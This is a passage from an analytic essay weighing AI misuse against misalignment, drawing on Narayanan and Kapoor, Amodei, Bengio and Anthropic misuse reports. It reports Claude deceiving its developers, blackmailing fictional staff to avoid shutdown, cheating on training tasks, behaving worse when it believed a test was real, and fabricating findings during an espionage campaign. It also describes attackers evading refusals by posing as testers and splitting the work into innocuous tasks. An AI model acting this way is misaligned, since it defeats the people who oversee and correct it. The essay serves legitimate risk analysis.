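Alexander and his colleagues find the treatment of systemic risks inconsistent. Nobody knows whether AI will weaken or strengthen social trust, and nobody has a precise model of the process, so this risk should count as speculative too. They think people should worry about it anyway, and see no reason to hold misalignment to a stricter standard. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that earlier technologies provide precedents for social disruption but none for a machine takeover. That is a reasonable ground for treating the two risks differently, but it relies on AI resembling earlier technologies, which is the point in dispute.

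The order also applies only for a limited time. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025, and say they do not know what will come after it. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about factories but could not have predicted computers. Alexander and his colleagues reply that people should prepare even for a crisis that is decades away, because earlier generations' delays made climate change and antibiotic resistance harder to solve.

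### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI policies into two approaches. Nonproliferation means limiting how many people and organisations have powerful AI, for example by requiring licences, restricting chip exports or banning open models. Resilience means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. They favour resilience, partly because they think nonproliferation is impossible to enforce. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost of building them keeps falling.

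Each approach could worsen the main danger the other is meant to reduce. If a few companies control all powerful AI, governments can supervise them more easily, which would help if a superintelligent AI might escape. But those companies would gain great economic and political power, and a flaw in one model could expose everyone who relied on it, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If many people have powerful AI, no single company dominates and defenders have good tools, but nobody can recall a dangerous model.

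Many measures avoid this conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and stronger democratic institutions, which they expect to help however AI develops. They would also pursue measures that might make a superintelligence harder to control, such as encouraging open models, but they would do so cautiously and be ready to change course. In the guide they add that they should have been clearer about the value of resilience against gradual social harms as well as catastrophes.

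Alexander and his colleagues support many of the same measures and call the authors "maybe 75% allies". They doubt that spreading AI widely makes it easier to respond to a shock. They argue that a government trying to cut off money to terrorists after an attack would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. They also deny that safety advocates generally want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. For instance, an agreement between the United States and China to slow down could reduce both misalignment and the concentration of power.

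The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) raised a different objection in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, which asked whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he agreed with them about jobs but not about safety, because new AI models can acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers did not expect. He thought this could justify extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. They replied that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly and worked, to some extent, only because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They said AI has no equivalent. They were more open to voluntary tests before release, which might give defenders time to prepare.

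People who rank misuse above misalignment can still disagree about what to do about it. Someone who fears terrorists above all might want as few people as possible to have the best models. Narayanan and Kapoor reach the opposite conclusion because they think restrictions will fail and defenders will benefit more from access. In the essay they qualified the second point for cybersecurity, writing that restrictions would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changed.

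### Two predictions to test

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions about control that later events could count against. One is that agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximise a single objective over a long period will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real situations. Reinforcement learning rewards successful behaviour, and it is notorious for producing unintended results. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent learned to circle one area, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race.

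The boat example supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since an agent going in circles threatens no one. But an agent could fail at its task and still do a lot of damage, or succeed by means that harm other people. The clearest evidence against their prediction would be an agent trained in this way that was good at real work and also caused serious harm in pursuit of its objective. A harmful agent whose training was unknown would be weaker evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor revised parts of their position in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems without a malicious user.

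They also predict that market forces will be the main reason people stay in control of AI, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Regulation would help, but they expect companies to want control anyway. The prediction would be supported if customers abandoned companies whose AI systems got out of control, and weakened if those companies kept growing. The blogger oliviahelens expects them to keep growing, because companies racing to build the best AI have a reason to tolerate errors if that lets them move faster, and because a system that seldom fails might still fail disastrously once.

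The self-driving companies are weaker evidence for this prediction than they first appear. Narayanan and Kapoor write that Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence, but a regulator made that decision, not the market. Markets also punish some failures much more than others. A customer will probably stop paying for an agent that deletes their files, but may be satisfied with one that finishes their work on time by damaging a stranger's computers. In that case, the company that sold the agent will lose money only if the stranger can identify the company and make it pay.

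## Late 2025 and early 2026: whether the ranking holds if autonomous agents arrive

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, to set out what they all believed. Kapoor and Larsen had attended a two-day workshop in July where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who also attended, brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The essay matters to the ranking of misuse because Narayanan and Kapoor accept in it a condition under which their view of AI would no longer hold.

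### Before and after strong AGI

The condition is that "strong AGI" arrives in the near future. The paper uses this term for AI that can learn, adapt, act autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and compares it to having "humans in the cloud". Such a system could do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

Both sides broadly agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. If AI takes over one part of a research project, the project speeds up, but not dramatically, because people still have to do the other parts. People who lose one task can usually move to another. Both sides also expect AI before strong AGI to work mostly as a tool, unable to run on its own for long periods.

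They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. By definition, it would be at least as good as people at switching to new tasks, so workers could not keep moving to tasks AI had not yet learned. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful, but they do not expect strong AGI that soon. They think a lab cannot produce it just by making language models larger, because the system would need long experience of the real world. If strong AGI came slowly by this route, their framework might remain helpful along the way.

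Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for strong AGI, all later than the dates they had given in April. Everyone in the group thought it would probably not arrive before 2029.

Narayanan and Kapoor ranked misuse above misalignment on the assumption that AI remains a normal technology, and they now say what would make that assumption false. Repeating their ranking without this condition therefore overstates their claim. The joint essay does not rank the two risks.

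The joint essay also does not support the idea that AI will have no goals of its own. Its authors all say that alignment is unsolved for current systems, and they expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss. They want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned, so controls should work even if alignment fails. For now, they would not let AI run data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor, then, rank misalignment low because they think people can limit what a misaligned system can do.

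The two sides still disagree about whether those limits would hold for superhuman AI and how far AI could speed up its own improvement. They agree that very rapid progress in secret would be dangerous.

Benchmark scores will not settle the dispute, because both sides thought AI might outscore the best human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to reliably book a flight to Paris in 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, whatever its benchmark scores. The group said it was working on measures that would better distinguish the two futures.

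The ranking could also fail before strong AGI arrives, because agents could become capable of causing a catastrophe while they are still worse than people at many ordinary tasks. An agent that cannot be trusted to book a flight might still work unattended for hours and be very good at breaking into computers. The Asterisk essay predicts that AI will lack long-run autonomy until strong AGI is close, which would make such an agent unlikely before then. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* team allows that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier.

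### How likely agents have to be

None of these authors says how likely capable agents would have to be for misalignment to rank above misuse. A simple formula, which none of them has proposed, shows what the answer depends on. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Take a fixed period, such as the next ten years, and let

- *p* be the chance that capable autonomous agents arrive,
- *t* be the chance of a catastrophe from misuse if AI stays a tool,
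- *a* be the chance of a catastrophe from misuse if agents arrive, and
- *m* be the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment if agents arrive.

Assume that misalignment cannot cause a catastrophe while AI is a tool, and that all catastrophes are equally bad. The total risk from misuse is then (1 − *p*)*t* + *pa*, and the total risk from misalignment is *pm*. Misuse leads when

(1 − *p*)*t* + *pa* > *pm*.

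If *a* is greater than *m*, misuse leads however likely agents are. If *a* is less than *m*, misuse leads only while

*p* < *t* / (*t* + *m* − *a*).

Suppose that *t* is 1%, *a* is 3% and *m* is 7%. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 7 − 3), or 20%.

| Chance that agents arrive (*p*) | Risk from misuse | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 3.5% |

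As autonomous agents become more likely, misuse drops from first to second in the ranking, but the risk from misuse still rises. A government that cut its defences against attackers because of the new ranking would be doing so while that risk was growing.

The threshold depends heavily on how dangerous tools are. The consistency objection, that a weak AI cannot help an attacker much, is a reason to choose a lower *t*. If *t* is 0.2%, the threshold falls to about 5%. For someone who is 90% sure that capable agents will not arrive, *p* is 10%, the risk from misuse is 0.48% and the risk from misalignment is 0.7%, so misalignment ranks first even for this sceptic. Doubting AI's abilities can therefore weaken the case for putting misuse first.

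Someone who thinks agents would help attackers enormously should raise *a* instead. With *t* at 1% and *a* at 6%, the threshold is 50%. Attacks that people have carried out with AI agents since late 2025 are evidence about *a*, and the 2026 break-ins that involved no malicious user are evidence about *m*.

Narayanan and Kapoor could also defend the ranking by arguing that *m* is low. In their guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. Slow progress towards strong AGI would keep *p* low, and good control would keep *m* low. If control cut *m* from 7% to 3.5% in the original example, the threshold would rise from 20% to 67%. At an *m* of 2.5%, misuse would rank first at every *p*. This defence needs control to work on very capable agents, which *AI 2027* doubts.

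Differences in severity can instead lower the threshold. A permanent takeover by a misaligned AI might be much worse than a terrorist attack that killed millions. If someone counts the takeover as twice as bad, 2*m* replaces *m* and the threshold in the original example drops from 20% to about 8%.

The formula leaves out accidents and systemic risks, so it can place misuse above misalignment but not above everything else.

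### Probabilities without a track record

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting numbers on any of this, because they think there are no past cases or precise models from which to calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe. They write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement and often produce estimates that differ by orders of magnitude.

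They add that people cannot reliably estimate a policy's effects either, and may not even know whether it would help or harm. The calculation also depends on values, since someone who cares about every person who might ever live could give extinction an almost unlimited weight, and other considerations would then barely matter.

The formula cannot determine which risk is larger. If *t* ranges from 0.1% to 10% while *a* and *m* stay the same, the threshold ranges from about 2% to 71%. Nobody has evidence good enough to narrow that range much.

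But the formula is still useful for checking whether an argument is complete, even without reliable numbers. A person who ranks misuse above misalignment must believe either that agents would be more dangerous in the hands of attackers than when misaligned, or that agents are unlikely enough given how dangerous tools already are. Doubting that agents will arrive is only part of the second belief, which also requires a view about *t*.

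Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help no matter how AI develops. The joint essay lists some that both sides support, such as independent audits and legal protection for outside researchers, and people can support these without ranking the risks.

Ranking risks matters more when a measure reduces one risk but increases another, as limits on open models might. In such cases, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They use it to argue against restrictions that assume superintelligence is coming. But reasonable people also reject the belief that AI would greatly help terrorists, so the principle would also count against restrictions based on that belief and does not support ranking misuse above misalignment.

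### Choosing not to build agents

The discussion so far has treated *p* as something to forecast, but *p* also depends on what developers decide to build. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a powerful AI designed not to be an agent. They do not share Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that people can control advanced AI. They argue that companies are heading towards superintelligent agents nobody knows how to make safe, and that the danger is severe enough to justify a different path even though its probability is unknown.

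Their alternative, "Scientist AI", would have two parts. A world model would generate theories to explain data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. A drug researcher could ask how likely a molecule is to damage the liver, then ask for the reasons behind the estimate. Developers would train the system to explain what people do and write, not to imitate or please them.

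Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how intelligent a system is, how strongly it pursues goals, and how many ways it has to affect the world, which they call its "affordances". A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world. Scientist AI is meant to keep the intelligence while reducing goal pursuit and affordances as much as possible.

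Even a system that only makes predictions can affect what it predicts. A forecast that a candidate will win an election may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest having the system answer as if describing a world in which it did not exist or had no influence. It then could not make its forecasts come true by publishing them.

They also argue that this kind of AI would become safer with more computing power. Its training would have a single best solution, giving the correct probability for each answer, and more computation would bring the system closer to it. They contrast this with current systems, which in some experiments became more prone to deception as developers scaled them up. The guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited computation, so a real system would have to approximate the solution. The paper sets out a research plan and does not present a finished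 system to test.

Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Suppose the agent cutting a firm's cloud-computing bill proposes to delete a server. The guardrail estimates a 5% chance that the server holds the only copy of the customer records. If the firm has set the limit at 0.1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A good guardrail lowers *m* in the formula.

Bengio and colleagues are explicit that their design is intended to prevent accidental loss of control, and that misuse would need further measures. A person could ask the system how to build a dangerous new weapon. A person could also turn it into an agent with a simple loop:

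1. Ask what to do next to achieve a goal.
2. Carry out the suggested action.
3. Give the system the result and ask again.

Bengio and colleagues would address this with guardrails based on Scientist AI itself, secure access to it, and laws. They do not estimate how well these would work. Someone who controlled the system's code could presumably remove the guardrails, so much would depend on preventing theft.

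The loop also shows how misuse and loss of control can overlap. The same steps would be misuse if the user wanted to kill people, but could end in misalignment if the user only wanted to make money. Someone who wants machines to replace humanity, as Bengio and colleagues say some people do, might also release an AI built to preserve itself. That catastrophe would begin with deliberate harm and end with an AI nobody could stop, so it belongs under both headings, but the formula counts each catastrophe under only one.

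If developers agreed to build only systems of this kind, *p* would fall but *t* would not, and *t* might well rise, because a reliable scientific assistant could help a weapon-maker more than today's chatbots can. Misuse would then probably outrank misalignment, but only because people had taken misalignment seriously enough to give up agents. It would be a mistake to treat that ranking as a reason to stop worrying about misalignment, because the ranking would depend on that worry.

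It is doubtful that such an agreement could last. Gwern had argued that competition would push companies from tools to agents, and Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pressure. They cite Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and note that governments also want military advantages. They think only global coordination can solve the problem, and they hope countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get most of AI's benefits without agents.

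### Amodei's reply to the Roomba argument

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects companies to build very capable agents soon. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reported that Amodei published his essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026, and recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. In it, Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear in one country in about 2027. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each genius could work alone on a task for days or weeks. He thinks such AI might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer.

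Amodei then considers the view that such an AI could not turn on people because developers will train it to do what people ask. On this view, an AI has no more source for an impulse to start killing people than a Roomba does. Amodei says he understands Yann LeCun to hold this position. That fits LeCun's 2019 remark that AI would be an existential threat only if people designed it to be one, although LeCun expected AI to make smaller mistakes.

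Amodei answers that developers do not fully control what training produces. He says the process is closer to growing something than to building it, and that AI systems have already shown deception, blackmail, flattery and cheating that nobody asked for. He gives three examples from experiments with Anthropic's model Claude.

- Researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. It then deceived and undermined Anthropic employees who gave it instructions.
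- Researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down. It sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Models from other leading companies often did the same.
- Researchers told Claude not to cheat in training tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway, and then became destructive in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers fixed this by telling it that cheating was allowed.

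Critics say experiments like these trap the model by making bad behaviour the logical response. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers notice only afterwards. The cheating experiment is his best evidence for this, because it used Anthropic's real training environments.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI does only what people ask, but they are much less useful for estimating *m*. Blackmail in a staged test does not show that a model would pursue a harmful goal for weeks in the outside world, and the evidence comes largely from Amodei's own company. But he also reports a reason tests might understate the danger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes detected that it was being tested, and when researchers altered a test model internally to make it treat the situation as real, it behaved worse. This casts some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's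 expectation that organisations will catch bad systems in minor tasks before trusting them with important ones.

Amodei also rejects the opposite view, that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. He thinks its proponents wrongly assume that a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency. In his account, models pick up many human-like motives and personalities from their training text, and later training selects among them. A model might become dangerous for stranger reasons, such as imitating rebellious machines from science fiction or taking a moral idea to an extreme. He considers misalignment a real risk, but doesn't think theory alone shows that it is inevitable or even probable.

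Another of Amodei's replies bears on LeCun's suggestion that a second AI could stop a dangerous one. Amodei points out that companies train their models in similar ways, and that most systems may derive from only a few models. If one goes wrong, the others may go wrong for the same reason.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is more worried than Amodei, criticised Amodei's essay in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He objected to Amodei calling some people's fears "quasi-religious", and thought the label "autonomy risks" played down the stakes. He also complained that Amodei considers only modest gains beyond human ability. If AI far surpassed Amodei's geniuses, *m* might be much higher than Amodei suggests.

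### Danger from obedient agents

Amodei then supposes that the geniuses do exactly what people tell them, and finds that almost as alarming. He argues that the people now most able to release a plague are usually the least likely to want to. A skilled virologist tends to have a good career and a lot to lose, while most people who want to kill at random lack the skill and discipline for it. An obedient AI expert could give them both. He worries less about a model revealing a single fact than about one coaching an amateur through weeks of mistakes, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

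This argument does not require agents, and some of Amodei's evidence is about the AI of 2025. He says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. That would be a reason to raise *t* as well as *a*. But a very small chance is still small after it doubles or triples, and the figure comes from the company that makes the models.

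Amodei also questions Narayanan and Kapoor's reliance on controlling dangerous materials as a defence. In an MIT study, 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled an order that included the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. Amodei supports a legal duty to screen such orders, but he also wants safeguards on models because a disease can spread faster than people can organise vaccines and treatment. The MIT result is good evidence that material controls were too weak to support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. It is also consistent with their complaint that governments spend too little on such defences.

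The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few attackers would use AI's help to carry out a biological attack. Such an attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and could take months of patient work. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it became widely possible, but he thinks the risk of a major attack is serious over several years and millions of people.

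Amodei worries "likely substantially more" about people using AI to seize or hold power. Dictators depend on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders. Obedient drones and surveillance systems would remove that limit. He is most concerned about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democratic governments with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own. Amodei counts this as misuse, while Narayanan and Kapoor count authoritarianism as a systemic risk. That difference alone makes his *a* larger.

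Both *a* and *m* also depend on whether agents obey. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued that catastrophic misuse of a highly capable AI requires it to do what its operators want. Suppose agents have a 60% chance of being reliably obedient, with a 5% chance of a catastrophe from misuse if they are and a 17.5% chance of one from misalignment if they are not. This gives *a* = 3% and *m* = 7%, the figures in the earlier example. If better training raised the chance of obedience to 80%, *a* would rise to 4% and *m* would fall to 3.5%. Misuse would then rank first at every *p*, although the total danger from agents would fall from 10% to 7.5%. The example exaggerates the effect, since an attacker could still use an agent that obeyed only most of the time.

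A person can therefore rank misuse above misalignment while fully expecting autonomous superintelligent agents, if they believe that developers will learn to make agents obey and that people will then use those agents to do terrible things. Amodei discusses autonomy risks before misuse but never says which is larger.

Amodei has been clearer about timing. In a later 2026 essay, written after Anthropic's Mythos models raised new fears about hacking, he wrote that biological risks might soon follow and that serious autonomy risks "may not be far behind". If he is right, defences against attackers are more urgent. But alignment research can take years, so it would have to start before the dangers it is meant to prevent appear.

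## November 2025 to September 2026: people use AI agents to attack

More autonomous AI could be more dangerous both when attackers use it and when nobody directs it to do harm. If agents help attackers enough, misuse could still rank above misalignment even once AI is more than a tool. In the threshold formula, this happens when *a*, the chance of a catastrophe from misuse once capable agents arrive, is greater than *m*, the chance of one from misalignment. There was little real evidence about *a* until November 2025, when Anthropic described a spying campaign in which an AI agent had done most of the work.

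### GTG-1002

Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

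Human operators chose the targets. Claude then explored the targets' systems, found weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the first break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

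These attackers had little reason to remove the human overseer, although Gwern had argued that competition would push people to do so. Even if the operator took the full ten minutes and Claude needed only an hour, removing the operator would have made that stage about 17% faster. An attacker can therefore get most of the benefit of an agent while still making the important decisions.

Claude was also unreliable. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a major discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle is smaller in hacking than in some other kinds of attack, because a hacker can test a password in seconds, while someone trying to grow a pathogen might wait weeks to learn that one instruction was wrong.

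Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators claimed to be security professionals testing their clients' defences, and they divided the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor had described this weakness with their phishing example, in which only the attacker's software contains the whole plan. The case supports their view that refusals cannot be the main defence. However, Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity and banned the accounts, so a company that runs a model can do more than train it to refuse.

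Outsiders have good reason to be cautious about how independently Claude acted. Anthropic is the only source for the 80 to 90% figure. It named no victims and published none of the technical traces that other security teams could use to look for the same attackers. It also did not define a unit of "tactical work". Someone who spends ten minutes choosing the right target may contribute more than an agent that scans computers for four hours, and a count of hours or commands would not reflect this. Since the group relied almost entirely on free, widely available hacking tools, a sceptic can also ask how much Claude added to what those tools already did automatically. A state-sponsored group could presumably have hired people to do the same work, so Claude may mostly have made it faster and cheaper.

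### From state spies to a lone hacktivist

Uplift is easier to see when the attacker has no state backing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates the report to 10 September and calls it the company's most detailed account of misuse. Anthropic found that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

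In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14 of them. The stolen material included records of party donors and members, and the hacktivist built a website where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic says campaigns on this scale would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

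Criminals have made similar gains. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money, broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Another operation, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, though a person made each targeting decision.

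The earlier model of an attack, in which a person and an AI each supply the ingredients they are better at, helps explain why agents matter. Suppose a would-be attacker gives up easily and has only a 0.2 chance of supplying the necessary planning and persistence. With a chatbot that supplies technical knowledge with probability 0.6 but cannot plan, the attack's chance of success is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%. An agent that can also plan and persist with probability 0.9 raises that chance to 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. Chatbots mainly help determined people who lack knowledge, while agents also help those who lack determination. Amodei's worry about biology is based on the same idea.

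But more autonomy did not reliably mean more damage. Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes", and reports that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. None of the attacks depended on an entirely new method. Anthropic thinks agents mainly make attacks cheaper, so criminals go after targets that were previously not worth the trouble. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of earning a criminal $10,000, so that it is worth $500 on average. If the work costs $2,000, the attack loses money on average. If an agent cuts the cost to $200, it becomes profitable.

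Fraud has grown in the same way. A studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. They talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026.

All this is good evidence that agents increase the number of attacks, but much weaker evidence that they bring a catastrophe closer. The thefts and frauds hurt many people, but none came close to causing mass death or the collapse of institutions, and a thousand more like them would not either. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such attacks are. The cases also involved Anthropic's less capable models. It found no misuse of its most powerful ones, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities. That could mean the safeguards on those models work, or that attackers had less access to them.

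### A simulated network attack

Tests of the strongest models give a better idea of what attackers might soon be able to do. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The model finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had finished before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

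A month later, the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the nine successes by the two versions of Mythos Preview had been spread at random across their 20 attempts, the newer version would have had six or more about 18% of the time. The results on a second simulated network are better evidence of improvement, because the newer version finished that attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version had never finished it. In February, the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete on its own had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded that trend.

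The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the AI Security Institute gave it network access at the start. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

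A small gain in reliability at each step can double an agent's chance of completing a long attack. As a rough calculation, suppose an agent has the same chance *s* of getting through each of 32 steps, and one failure ends the attack. Its chance of finishing is then *s*³². A 30% chance of finishing corresponds to an *s* of about 96.3%, and a 60% chance to about 98.4%.

Now suppose that a competent person is watching and can rescue half of the failed steps.

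| Agent's reliability per step | Finishes alone | Finishes with a person's help |
|---|---|---|
| 96.3% | 30% | 55% |
| 98.4% | 60% | 77% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 98% |

As long as agents still make mistakes, an agent is more dangerous with a skilled attacker than alone, which is a reason to expect *a* to be greater than *m* at first. But the attacker's contribution shrinks as agents improve, and at 99.9% reliability it hardly matters whether anyone is watching. The comparison then depends mostly on how many people want to cause a catastrophe and how often an agent would begin a harmful course of action without being told to. The institute's test measured neither, because the institute told the model to attack.

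### Novices in a laboratory

AI misuse could most plausibly kill millions through biology, but the best experiment in that field found that access to AI models had little effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received safety training and a session on using AI but no other instructions, so they had to work out for themselves what to do and which materials to use.

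The main outcome was whether a participant finished the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues did find signs of a modest benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes the doubling but not the tripling that Amodei thought Anthropic's own measurements suggested. Anthropic and the researchers may have measured different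 things, and outsiders can examine only the trial in detail.

The participants' experience supports the argument that an amateur often cannot recognise a bad answer. People with AI submitted their first orders sooner, but the models frequently recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, so they got their orders right no more often than people without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

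The trial ended in August 2025, before the release of today's frontier models, and later studies of computer-based work suggest the opposite. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), cites an experiment on eight sets of such tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The agents tested for *ABC-Bench* (2026) matched or exceeded human experts on tasks that combine biology with software. In one laboratory test for that benchmark, an AI model wrote a procedure for assembling DNA and a robot carried it out successfully. If robots did more of the handling, an amateur's lack of manual skill would matter less. But none of these results shows that a novice with a 2026 model could complete the work that nearly everyone in the trial failed to complete.

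Anthropic's tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could help a skilled user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models, and it has added stronger safeguards as a precaution.

So far, autonomy has helped attackers most in hacking, where an agent can perform every step on a computer. A biological attack could be more catastrophic, but a person still has to obtain and handle the materials. The evidence for a higher *a* is therefore strongest for hacking, where the worst outcome is probably less severe, unless an attack can shut down something like a power grid for a long time.

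### Attackers need no organisation to change

These developments challenge Narayanan and Kapoor's best-known argument, that society adopts AI slowly. In an exchange with them about this in May 2026, Derek Thompson granted that attackers and defenders normally compete over a new technology until they reach a new balance, as burglars and locksmiths do. But by Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he cited hacking and biological weapons and expected AI to become dangerous quickly in many more fields.

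In their reply, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that slow adoption does not hold attackers back. The French-speaking hacktivist, for example, was one person with stolen access to Claude who had no managers to persuade or regulators to satisfy. Slow adoption therefore supports their forecast about jobs but not their optimism about misuse, which depends on the balance between attack and defence and on society's ability to become more resilient.

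Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is the history of computer security. Automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing and money to pay for the work. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI will continue this pattern. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, the blogger Dean Ball gives another reason for optimism. Companies that maintain software almost always want to fix its flaws, so a model like Mythos should make the world's software safer if it reaches them. Governments have mixed motives because they sometimes keep a flaw secret to spy on others.

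Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a while when the first computer worms spread across the internet, and that 15-year-olds could take down major websites. They accept that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended.

If organisations adopt AI as slowly as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, this problem gets worse. A software company may use AI to find a flaw and publish the repair the next day, but a hospital is safe only once it has installed the repair, and hospitals are the sort of organisation Kapoor and Narayanan expect to change slowly. Attackers can adopt AI at once while many defenders cannot, so attackers may have the advantage for years even if defenders eventually gain more. Kapoor and Narayanan call for more money and planning for defence,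 and complain that the US government is bad at both.

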